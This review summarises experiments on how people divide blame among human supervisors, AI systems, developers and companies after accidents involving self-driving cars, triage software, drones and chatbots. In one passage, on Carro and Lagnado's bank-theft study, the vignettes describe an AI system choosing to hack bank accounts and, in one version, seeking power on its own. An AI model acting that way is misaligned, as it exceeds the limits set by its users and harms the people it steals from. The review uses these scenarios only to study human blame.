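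Kate's blame ratings were also high, at 61 and 50 points, in the versions where the company had told her that the car didn't need her attention. She was still an adult in the driver's seat with a phone in her hand, and many people evidently thought that the company's assurance didn't fully excuse her. Requiring oversight therefore added to the blame she already received. In the first experiment, it raised her rating to that of a driver who had the self-driving mode switched off.

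The participants rated the company that had built the car and put it on the road, but not the car itself. These results are therefore evidence about whether supervision protects a developer or deployer from blame. In other experiments, researchers asked about the machine.

### A manual mode that came too late

Supervisors usually have a duty to watch and some means of stepping in. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) isolated the means of stepping in. They examined whether people blame someone more for an AI system's mistake merely because the system had a setting that would have let that person take over.

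One scenario in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) is set in 2035. Someone has bought a fully autonomous car that is safer than human drivers. It swerves into traffic and hits another car, badly injuring both drivers. Half of the 136 Norwegian participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode and that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and who was liable for the victims' losses.

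Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They thought the manufacturer more liable than the owner overall, but less liable when the car had a manual mode than when it didn't. The researchers found the same pattern for a surgical robot that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that missed a cancer, and a stock-picking program that put all of a widow's money into a company hours before it went bankrupt. They concluded that a manual mode also reduces blame of the AI system itself. Unlike Copp and colleagues' second experiment, these results support both halves of the claim, that the human gets more blame and that the machine and its maker get less.

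Arnestad and colleagues report that people get more blame even when they lack the time or ability to take control. Their study is one of the closest experimental matches to a moral crumple zone, because the people who received the extra blame could not have prevented the harm when it happened. It also supports the suspicion that an override button makes supervisors look more capable than they are.

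It would be odd to blame an owner for letting a car drive itself if it drives better than people do, even if the owner could have driven manually from the start. Participants in a further experiment seem to have blamed the human anyway. The researchers told 454 Americans about an autonomous car that injured a child, and varied whether the AI system made mistakes as often as human drivers or less often. A manual mode made participants more inclined to see the human as a cause of the accident, and made it easier for them to imagine the human doing something that would have avoided it. Both beliefs went with more blame. Participants still held the human responsible when the AI system was the safer driver.

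This can happen because a steering wheel makes it easy to think "if only she had been driving" and to forget that on most trips her driving would have made a crash more likely. People also want a manual mode, even though having one gets them blamed. When the researchers asked 97 Americans to choose between two autonomous cars, most wanted the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the autonomous mode drove better.

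Supervisors who have no real choice may judge themselves more gently than these observers would. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone rather than read about one. Each participant watched ten videos in which the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to pick one of six responses or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the responses it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

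Participants who had only one possible response felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the outcome. Having six responses instead of two made no detectable difference, so it seems to matter only whether people have a choice at all. Participants' ratings of the developer did not change. Their ratings of the AI system differed somewhat between the groups with one and six responses, although Faas and colleagues summarise them as unchanged.

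The supervisors were judging themselves, and people like to excuse themselves, so supervisors may not be fairer judges than readers. But the participants with one response had a good excuse, because they could only approve it or refuse to act. If observers would blame them as heavily as they blame the owner of a car with an unusable manual mode, supervisors and the public will disagree most sharply when the supervisor had least control.

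### Taking the nurse out of the loop

The triage experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* come closest to comparing a hospital where the nurse has to check an AI system's rankings with one where the nurse doesn't. In the first experiment, 260 people read about a patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. The versions differed in whether a human was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Participants rated the AI system, the nurse operating it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

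Readers blamed the nurse about equally in the loop and on the loop, and far less out of it. The researchers report a Cohen's d above 1.39 for this gap, meaning the group averages were at least 1.39 standard deviations apart. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average reader of a supervised version blamed the nurse more than about nine in ten readers of the unsupervised version did. Supervision also made a medium to large difference to the ratings of the IT staff and the board (d above 0.73), but the AI system's ratings stayed the same.

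Surprisingly, participants blamed the nurse no more for approving a ranking than for failing to correct one. They largely ignored the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop, which scholars and people who write rules for AI emphasize. If the participants are typical, a hospital that moves its nurses from approving every ranking to watching a screen will not spare them much blame when a patient dies, even though each nurse will be responsible for many more decisions at once.

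The second experiment, with 520 people, used the same three arrangements and also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it failed them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. Blame for the nurse did not fall, and blame for the AI system did not change. By the researchers' figures, whether the system met the conditions explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Most psychologists would call that a small effect, though the researchers call the increases pronounced.

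So people do notice bad design and assign more blame to the people behind it, but they don't blame the nurse any less. This fits the view that one person's fault doesn't reduce another's, and it suggests that finding fault with the software may not clear a supervisor. It doesn't show that people ignore a supervisor's capacity to prevent harm, because a badly designed system could still leave the nurse with enough time and information to catch the mistake. Comparing a version that gave the nurse four seconds with one that gave four minutes would test that more directly.

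The AI system's ratings stayed steady, even though a manual mode reduced blame of AI in Arnestad and colleagues' work. Perhaps people judge software by its error, which was the same in every version of the triage story, whereas a manual mode may have suggested that the machine was only doing what its owner had allowed. People may also have a rough fixed opinion of how much blame any machine can bear, but experiments that change what the machine decides for itself make that explanation less likely.

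### How much the machine decides for itself

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked into hundreds of bank accounts and stole millions of dollars. In one version, a user named Henry Brown tells the system to make money quickly by breaking into the accounts. In another, he only tells it to "generate money quickly", and the system itself decides to hack. In the most extreme version, he only mentions that he needs money for a political campaign. The system then starts seeking power of its own accord and robs the bank to get it.

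The researchers later swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave Henry the instruction and he did the hacking. In a further experiment, they went back to the original roles and added a careless developer. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100:

| What happens | Henry's blame | AI system's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack and the AI system carries it out | 87 | 47 | – |
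| Henry asks for money and the AI system chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI system chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| The AI system orders the hack and Henry carries it out | 87 | 57 | – |
| The AI system asks for money and Henry chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| Henry orders the hack; the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry asks for money and goes shopping; the developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

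The blame people assign to a machine can change a lot. When the AI system chose the means, its blame rose by about 27 points and Henry's fell by about 37. Letting it choose the goal as well changed neither figure. These participants seem to have cared whether the system chose the means, which is autonomy in the engineers' sense, but not whether it chose the goal, which is autonomy in the philosophers' sense.

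The swapped roles show that people still hold machines to a different standard. An AI system that chose to rob the bank got 74 points of blame, and a man who made the same choice got 94. When they were following an order, the AI system got 47 and the man got 87. Orders therefore reduced the machine's blame by 27 points but the man's by only 7, presumably because people think that the man could have refused. The gap between man and machine was wider when the machine seemed to have less choice, as the explanation of machines as "less free" would predict.

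The last row of the table comes closest to a failure of supervision. After making his request, Henry leaves the AI system running and goes out for groceries. The developer says it expects users to watch the system continuously, and doing so might have exposed the theft in time. But the developer failed to run proper security tests that, according to experts, could have revealed the problem in advance. Henry's blame was 36 in this version, compared with 50 in the earlier version that mentioned neither his absence nor the developer's failings. The AI system's blame fell from 74 to 68, a difference that could be due to chance.

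This appears to contradict Copp and colleagues, since Henry neglected his duty to supervise and got less blame. But readers learned at the same time that he had walked away and that a company had released a dangerous product without testing it, and the company's failure may have outweighed his. Readers may also have been unimpressed when the company said that customers should have been watching a system it hadn't tested itself. Henry was also an ordinary user with a vague request, whom nobody had hired to monitor anything, while Kate was a professional whose job was to watch the road.

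Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI system. Their final experiment makes the first part of this conclusion less certain. They divided the AI system into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a separate tool, which carried them out. They added no human, yet Henry's blame for asking for money fell from 50 to 28. Perhaps adding anything else that people could blame, whether a company or a piece of software, makes the least guilty person seem less blameworthy.

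Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested more directly how people blame supervisors whose duties stay the same while the machine becomes more capable. They gave 145 people short reports of accidents in which a machine had injured somebody in a place such as a car factory. The reports were identical except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". Participants blamed the robots slightly more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and thought them more capable of self-control and planning. But they blamed the manager responsible for employees' safety equally either way. In a later experiment about a military robot involved in a civilian's death, participants blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one, but didn't blame the human responsible for operating it safely any less.

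In the triage experiments, changing the nurse's job changed how much blame the nurse received but didn't affect the machine's blame. When Dawtry and Callan changed the machine instead, its blame changed and the supervisor's did not. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a supervisor and a machine always share a single pool of blame.

Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found what looks more like a trade-off. According to NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, they showed 164 people several workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. In some, the human operated the robot, while in others the robot was autonomous and the human only monitored it. Participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. They blamed a non-autonomous robot only slightly more than the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human.

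The university's press release makes the effect sound stronger than the study's abstract does. The release says people "usually blamed the robot" if it was autonomous, while the abstract says humans generally got the most blame. The human who monitored an autonomous robot had a lighter task than the one who operated a robot directly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving the robot more freedom from the effect of giving the human less to do.

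### Monitoring compared with deciding alone

*When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) seems to show that someone who monitors an AI system gets less blame than someone who doesn't, the opposite of what we might expect if supervision attracts blame. The researchers took four real cases in which an AI system had done something that people would call immoral if a human had done it, and rewrote them so that the decision came from an AI system alone, a human alone, a human monitoring an AI system, or a human who had received an AI system's recommendation.

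Participants faulted humans who monitored the AI system less than those who decided alone or received a recommendation. How the decision was made had little effect on how much they faulted the AI system. In both kinds of joint decision, they faulted the AI system less than the human and thought its conduct more permissible. The researchers warned that people might strategically use AI systems as scapegoats for their own wrongdoing.

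Differences in whom the monitor is compared with explain most of the conflict with the other experiments. The triage experiment compared a supervising nurse with a nurse who had no control over the system, while Shank and colleagues compared a monitor with a person who made the harmful decision alone. A monitor could easily get more blame than the nurse without control and less than the person who decided alone. If so, appointing someone to watch a machine would expose that person to blame, while bringing a machine into someone's existing job and leaving them to monitor it would reduce their blame. Nyilasy and colleagues instead compared a human whose teammate was an AI system with one whose teammate was human (rated about 66 and 51 out of 100, respectively, in one study).

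Copp and colleagues' experiments include both kinds of comparison, and the one with a lone driver is harder to explain. In the first experiment, Kate received 74 points of blame both when she was supposed to be overseeing the car and when the self-driving mode was off. In the second, she received 60 and 65, respectively. If monitoring is a much lighter burden than acting alone, her blame should have dropped more when the machine was driving.

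Kate's phone may be the reason. It appears in every version of the story, but using it is a clear breach of duty only when she is supposed to be watching the road, as a supervisor or a driver. Under the path model, someone with an obligation and an obvious way to meet it should get a lot of blame, and Kate only had to look up from her phone. An attentive monitor who can't tell that the machine has gone wrong, or who notices a second too late, is in a different position. Copp and colleagues did not include a version in which Kate watches the road carefully and the car still kills the pedestrian, so it is hard to know how much of a supervisor's blame comes from having the job and how much comes from doing it badly.

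Shank and colleagues found that blame depended on whether a human monitored an AI system or acted on its recommendation, but the triage participants blamed a nurse in the loop and a nurse on the loop about equally. This disagreement is smaller but harder to explain, though it may arise because the in-the-loop roles in the two studies differ slightly. Someone who receives a recommendation may still seem to be making the decision, with the machine as an adviser, while a nurse who authorises a ranking may seem to be checking a decision the machine has already made. If so, blame depends on whose decision it appears to be, and requiring a nurse's approval doesn't by itself make the decision the nurse's.

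The findings on blame for the machine conflict less than those on blame for the human. Shank and colleagues and the triage researchers both found that changing the human's part in the decision hardly affected how much people faulted the AI system. Among the experiments that changed the human's position without changing the machine's autonomy, only Arnestad and colleagues' found a drop in blame for the AI system.

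### Dividing blame and rating each party

Part of the disagreement over machines and companies may arise because some studies ask participants to rate each party on its own scale, while others ask them to divide a fixed total, usually 100%. The two methods can give different results even when people's opinions are the same.

In Copp and colleagues' second experiment, participants thought the company at least as responsible when it required oversight (an average rating of 59) as when it did not (57). Kate's average rating was 60 with oversight and 50 without. If we convert these ratings into shares of the blame between the two of them, the company's share is about 50% with oversight and 53% without. By that measure, requiring oversight helped the company, but only because Kate's higher rating made the total larger.

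The better method depends on the question. Dividing a total amount of blame suits questions about shares, such as how to split a bill for damages, but it is a bad way to find out whether people blame a machine less in absolute terms.

Joo's results in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* seem to depend on the method. The experiments were about how human an AI system seems, and did not vary supervision. In the first study, 180 people read about AI systems that had done things such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas, then divided responsibility among the AI system, the programmer, the company and the government. The more of a mind they saw in the AI system, the more responsibility they gave it and the less they gave the company.

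In the second study, Joo had some participants read about an AI system with a name, an age, hobbies and a dog, while others read a plain description. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate seven-point scale. They blamed the more human-like AI system more, but blame for the company and the other parties did not change reliably and, if anything, tended to rise. In the third study, the AI system was a guitar player called Tony, and participants went back to dividing 100% of the blame. The AI system's share rose, and the company's share fell again.

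So the company benefited both times participants had to divide the blame, but not when they could blame everyone as much as they liked. Joo advises caution about the findings for this reason. Caution is also warranted because the three studies used different stories, and the first measured how human the AI system seemed to people without changing it. In the third, which had 101 participants, the drop in the company's blame was barely statistically significant, and only on a test that looked for a change in the expected direction. Joo's results are a good reason to be careful about how blame is measured, but a clean test of the measurement's effect would give people the same story and randomly assign them to one method or the other.

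In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. People blamed a driver more than someone using an autonomous car, and a soldier more than one who had handed the duty to a robot. As the humans became less involved, or knew less about the programming that led to the harm, blame shifted towards the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. This happened whether participants rated how much blame each party deserved or divided 100 points among them, so it can't be only a result of making them divide a fixed total.

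McManus and colleagues varied how far the human was involved in the harm, which is a bigger change than telling a driver to keep watching. It is reasonable to think that people blame a manufacturer more when its machine replaces the driver altogether, and that asking someone to supervise the machine does little to reduce that blame. Copp and colleagues' second experiment fits both ideas. The company's rating rose from 34 to between 57 and 59 when the car was driving itself, whatever the company had said about oversight.

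The method matters more in Furlough and colleagues' study of robots. Their participants divided the blame, so the autonomous robot could get more only if the human or the surroundings got less. We can't tell whether people blamed the human less when the human was only monitoring, or blamed the human just as much and the robot more. Dawtry and Callan used separate ratings and found only the second pattern.

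People still divide blame among the parties to some extent when they rate each one separately. Henry's rating fell by more than 20 points when Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, although participants could have given all three parties the maximum. The list of parties a researcher asks about can therefore affect the answers under either method. Participants may blame a nurse more when an experiment asks only about the nurse and an AI system than when it also asks about the hospital's board, its IT staff and the company that sold the software.

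## Experiments that put a human and a machine in the same role

In nearly all the experiments so far, a person supervised a machine. Readers who blame the nurse for missing the software's mistake may be reacting to the nurse's role as supervisor, or they may just find it more natural to blame a human than a program. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing who fills each role, for instance by having a junior doctor rank the patients or a second program check the rankings. If supervision shifts blame, it should do so whoever fills the roles, while a tendency to judge humans and machines by different standards should appear even without supervision.

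### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports most of these experiments. They described cars with a primary driver, who does the driving, and a secondary driver, who monitors the first and steps in if the first makes an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine, which gives four combinations. A machine driving while a human monitors resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse resembles Toyota's Guardian, a system that can override the driver in an emergency.

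In every story, the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly steers into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver makes a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver could swerve into the next lane but doesn't, so both make a mistake. Most failures of supervision are missed interventions, including the Uber crash behind the story of Kate and her phone.

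Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. In the first experiment, when only one driver had made a mistake, that driver scored about 64 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. But when both had made mistakes, humans scored about 17 points higher than machines, and a second experiment found the same gap.

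Awad and colleagues trace this gap to the machine, whose ratings fell when a human was also at fault. These were the machine's average ratings in the missed interventions:

| Who drives and who supervises | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives alone | – | 76 |
| Machine drives, machine supervises | 68 | – |
| Machine drives, human supervises | 57 | 60 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | 53 | 49 |

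A machine with a human supervisor was therefore blamed 16 points less than a machine driving alone, which supports the claim that supervision lowers blame for the agent being supervised. But the machine was blamed even less in the last row, where it supervised a human driver, so being supervised can't explain the reduction there. It seems to have been enough that a human had also made a mistake. Part of the 16-point drop might come from having any second driver, since a machine supervised by another machine scored 68, though that score and the 76 come from different experiments.

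These experiments give less support to the idea that supervising in itself attracts blame. When both drivers had made mistakes, a driver's rating differed by less than two points between the secondary and primary roles in four of the five experiments, and was about seven points lower in the secondary role in the other. A supervisor who misses an error gets roughly as much blame as the driver who makes it. This is compatible with the triage experiments, which compared a supervising nurse with one who had no control over the rankings, but it suggests that in a shared car, whether a driver is human affects blame more than whether that driver is supervising.

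Low expectations of machines don't seem to explain the gap, because participants rated the human and the machine about equally competent, whether they answered before or after reading about the crash. Awad and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that people prefer to explain harm by someone's voluntary act than by a physical cause, and that they may see a machine driver as something between the two.

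The gap also varied a lot in size. It was about 4 points when the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and about 11 when the story looked like a newspaper article. When the researchers showed the same articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was less than 3 points, though humans still got more blame than machines in 33 of the 40 demographic groups examined. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too mildly to malfunctioning cars, but 3 points out of 100 is not much evidence for that. The last experiment had by far the best sample, so the gap among Americans is probably nearer to 3 points than to 17, at least for stories like these.

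### One driver, or one mistake

Other researchers have found that people blame machines more than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave participants several short stories about a driver whose mistake causes a crash. For some participants the driver was a person in an ordinary car, and for others it was an automated car. There was no second driver, so the participants judged either a machine or a human acting alone.

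Participants in both experiments (198 and 317 people) blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistake. The differences were small, and in the second experiment the result for simple driving situations was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation made a bigger difference. In the second experiment, average blame across humans and machines was about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in a novel one and 47 in a complex one.

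The harsher treatment of machines is puzzling. Participants thought the same situation was more difficult for a machine than for a human, and they generally blamed drivers less in difficult situations, so they should have been more lenient with the machine. They were also slightly more likely to expect a mistake from the machine, so they weren't blaming it more because they had expected it to drive better. Franklin and colleagues think people may require machines to meet a higher standard before letting them drive, regardless of how well they expect them to perform. In support of this, participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

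Liu and Du studied blame for crashes in partly automated cars, where a human supervises the driving and can take control. According to *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, their participants read about crashes caused by either the automation or the human. When the automation was the cause, participants assigned more blame to it and its manufacturer, thought the victim should get more compensation, and found the crash more severe and less acceptable. This happened whether the victim was injured or killed. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation arouse stronger negative feelings, which then increase the blame, much as Alicke's theory would predict.

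The participants already knew whether the human or the automation had caused the crash, so we can't tell from the comparison how they would divide the blame if the automation had failed and the supervisor had failed to correct it. The headline of the release could easily mislead, because it suggests that people who read about a crash in a supervised car will mostly blame the car.

### Humans who aren't supervising anyone

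In the bank-lending studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, neither teammate supervised the other. In the first study, participants gave the human 7 points out of 100 more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In the other studies, the gap was up to about 14 points. It was similar for a serious wrong (falsifying clients' financial information) and a minor one (putting the wrong numbers on files).

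People also held themselves more responsible when their teammate was an AI system. In the fourth study, participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves 56 points of responsibility with an AI teammate and 45 with a colleague. Participants who read about somebody called Jo gave Jo 64 and 55 points. People were more lenient with themselves than with Jo, but an AI teammate raised the score by about the same amount in both cases. In the drone simulation by Faas and colleagues, by contrast, supervisors felt less responsible when they had only one option. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants didn't have that reason to feel less responsible, because the stories didn't restrict what the human could do.

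All the ratings came from sliders with the human at one end and the teammate at the other, so we can't tell whether people thought the human more responsible or the AI system less so. People also didn't always hold the human mainly responsible. In the first study, participants took 48 points of the responsibility themselves when they worked with an AI system, leaving slightly more than half for the machine, and 41 when they worked with a colleague.

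Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation, that people see the AI system as less free to choose, accounts for part of the gap. In the second study, adjusting for perceived autonomy reduced the gap from about 12 points to 7. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the AI system as less free so that their rating fit the answer they had just given.

In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found a similar effect for people who had even less to do with the harm. They compared a passenger in an ordinary taxi, a passenger in a driverless taxi and the owner of a private driverless car. None of the three was driving, and the vehicles caused identical injuries to a pedestrian. Across seven experiments, the 2,668 participants held the driverless taxi's passenger and the private car's owner more responsible than the ordinary taxi's passenger. The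 result was the same for Chinese and South Korean participants, and even when the person being judged was not in the driverless vehicle.

These passengers had no duty to watch the road and no means of stopping the car, so their extra responsibility can't have come from supervising. Participants didn't think the passengers had more control, either, but did expect them to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car. It is hard to see why that should count against a passenger, since anyone who gets into an ordinary taxi also knows that drivers sometimes hit people. But the finding suggests that human supervisors would receive some of their blame even if they weren't supervising, simply because they chose to use a machine or were working beside one.

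*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports contrary results. In three studies, 628 participants judged humans and machines that acted autonomously in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and in the first two studies this difference was the same for humans and machines. The researchers conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans if they see the machines as acting autonomously.

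In the third study, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was the human or the machine. This looks more like a shared pool of blame than most results for supervisors do. It also means that a machine may get less blame because someone else is at fault, rather than because people have special sympathy for machines. Neither agent supervised the other, though, and Dawtry and Callan found no such trade-off when a manager was responsible for the safety of a robot whose autonomy varied.

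### Trainers, developers and therapists

Replacing a human worker with a machine can also change how people judge those higher up in the organisation. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who talks to a therapist and harms herself a few hours later. The therapist is either Ben, who answers calls at a helpline, or BeBetter, an AI assistant. Alex founded the service and either trains the helpline's staff or develops the AI system. Carol, a clinician, recommended the service. The researchers also varied whether the therapist was warm, followed a script or was uncaring.

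Participants blamed the AI therapist and the human therapist about equally, however caring the therapist was. They blamed an uncaring human therapist much more than the person who trained him, but there was no reliable difference between their blame for an uncaring AI therapist and for the person who developed it. They also assigned more blame overall in the AI version. Since blame for the therapist hardly changed between versions, most of the extra blame seems to have gone to the people behind the AI.

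Participants' explanations fit this. About 20% of the comments on the human version mentioned how directly someone was involved in the harm, compared with 8% of those on the AI version. People may think of a trainer as someone who prepares an employee to make independent decisions, and of a developer as someone whose own decisions still shape what the program does. Participants also thought Alex was better able to foresee the harm than BeBetter was, at least when the system was scripted or uncaring.

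Qiao and colleagues call Alex the therapist's supervisor, but Alex wasn't monitoring the conversation and couldn't have stepped in. The study is therefore evidence about developers, not about people who watch a machine at work. It suggests that developers can't rely on the machine to take the blame for them. It also shows that people can blame the humans around a machine more than those around a human in the same job, without blaming the machine less than that human.

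At least one participant rejected the question, writing that BeBetter was a computer program and so "cannot carry ANY culpability". An average rating for a machine can therefore combine the views of people who think it did nothing very wrong with those of people who think a machine can't do wrong at all.

### Orders and the chain of command

Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people whether they were comfortable making moral judgements about machines. In their three studies, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system has to decide whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound. Firing puts a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike risks a terrorist attack. Among participants, 72% were comfortable judging the AI system, but only 51% were comfortable judging the autonomous drone. The main results cover only the participants who were comfortable,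 so they leave out about half the people who read about the autonomous drone.

People who were willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to all three agents, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch the strike. But according to *Low-rank human-like agents*, a later paper on teams of humans and machines, they blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while they blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision.

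Malle, Magar and Scheutz think this is because people see a pilot as part of a social structure, in this case the military, that provides moral justifications for what its members do. A pilot who launches the strike can appear to be doing what the armed forces are there to do, and one who cancels it can appear to be going against them. The researchers think people less readily see a machine as part of such a structure, so it is excused less for acting in line with the structure and blamed less for going against it.

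This seems to contradict Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery scenario, in which following an order excused the AI system much more than the man. But an order can either excuse an act, by suggesting that the agent had no real choice, or justify it, if the order comes from someone with the authority to make the act right. Nobody has the authority to order a bank robbery, so that order could only excuse, and people find it easier to believe that a machine had no choice. A military command does have authority over its pilots, and most participants thought that the strike should go ahead. Such an order can justify what the pilot does, and people seem less willing to apply that justification to a machine.

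Suppose the hospital tells its nurses to accept the software's rankings unless they have a clear reason not to. By the same reasoning, a nurse might then get more blame for a death after overruling a good ranking than after approving a bad one, even if both mistakes were equally honest. The policy gives some justification for approving the bad ranking, whereas overruling the good one goes against both the software and the hospital. The drone studies don't test this, because the pilot was making the decision and not checking someone else's.

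### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement over whether people blame machines more or less than humans comes from studies comparing different situations. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine alone with a human alone, while Awad and colleagues' main result is about a machine and a human who both make mistakes in the same car. People can blame a machine more than a human when each acts alone and still blame it less when both fail together.

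Blame also depends on what people know about the mistake. When the story makes clear that only one party did wrong, people mostly blame that party, whether human or machine, as in Meier and colleagues' studies and Awad and colleagues' bad interventions. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't specify who was at fault, and people tended to blame the human. This could matter for real supervisors, because journalists often can't say exactly what went wrong in early reports. An investigation that later finds a fault in the software may therefore help the supervisor more than the experiments with two clear mistakes suggest.

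Liu and Du's result doesn't fit this pattern. People judged the automation more harshly even though the crashes had a known cause, while Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference when only one driver had made a mistake. This is possibly because the driver at fault in those single-mistake stories was always the secondary one, who had overruled a correct decision. People may find overruling a correct decision equally bad from a human or a machine, and still be angrier at a machine that makes a mistake while driving. An experiment could easily check this by having the primary driver cause a crash that no secondary driver could have prevented.

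It is also unclear why the machine's blame fell in Awad and colleagues' experiments when a human supervisor was present, but stayed the same in the triage experiments. Awad and colleagues' second experiment combined some participants' ratings of the car with others' ratings of the company that made it, so opinions about the company could explain part of the fall from 76 to 60. They can't explain all of it, because participants in the first experiment rated only the car and still gave it 11 points less blame with a human supervisor than with a machine one. Perhaps a driver who could have swerved and didn't draws more attention away from the machine than a nurse who leaves a ranking unchanged.

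It is also unclear why the gap between humans and machines was about 11 points among online volunteers but less than 3 in the representative sample, when both groups read the same articles. If the smaller figure is right, Meier and colleagues may have found no difference between humans and machines partly because their three studies, with 628 people in total, were too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

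## Measurements of what supervisors can actually prevent

Supervisors who miss an error deserve blame for it only if they could have caught it. People who read a short description of a crash have to guess whether the driver could have prevented it. But researchers have put people in charge of real or simulated machines and recorded how often they notice a fault and how quickly they respond.

### Why watching a machine is hard

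Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and people struggle to keep paying attention to it. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports that people who kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove. They also reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and dozed off more often. The job itself therefore causes part of the drop in vigilance, and someone who would have stayed alert while driving may not stay alert while supervising.

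Inattentive supervisors also lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what the machine is doing and what is happening around it. Regaining it takes time. A driver who looks up has to find the other cars and judge their speeds before steering sensibly, and a nurse who returns to the triage screen has to work out who has arrived and what is wrong with them.

Over time, supervisors can lose the skills they need to step in. Bainbridge (1983) called this one of the "ironies of automation". People who hand routine work to a machine get less practice at it but are still expected to take over when the machine fails. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) felt that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

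### How long a takeover takes

The driver of a Level 3 car may look away from the road until the car requests a takeover, so the delay between the request and the response limits what the driver can prevent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

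These averages make supervision look easier than it is, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a study of Level 3 driving, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to start responding, and the slowest took 16.30. If a car gave every driver five seconds, the average driver would have time to start responding, but the slowest would not. Drivers also need time to avoid the crash after they first press the brake.

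Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have some time to spare, but worse when the warning comes unnecessarily early, partly because they may mistake it for a false alarm.

Some cars give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports road tests in which one car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on these warnings would have had about a fifth of the average takeover time. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for cases where the car gives no warning at all, perhaps because it has failed to recognise an object in the road.

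When a warning comes late, only a driver who was already watching the road could prevent a crash. A Level 2 driver has a duty to watch, so the late warning alone doesn't excuse them. But whether blame is fair also depends on how long anyone could have kept watching.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Supervisors can also miss errors when they have plenty of time and all the information. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A nurse makes the first kind of error by approving a low ranking despite seeing a worrying blood pressure, and the second by never checking the blood pressure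 because the software raised no alarm.

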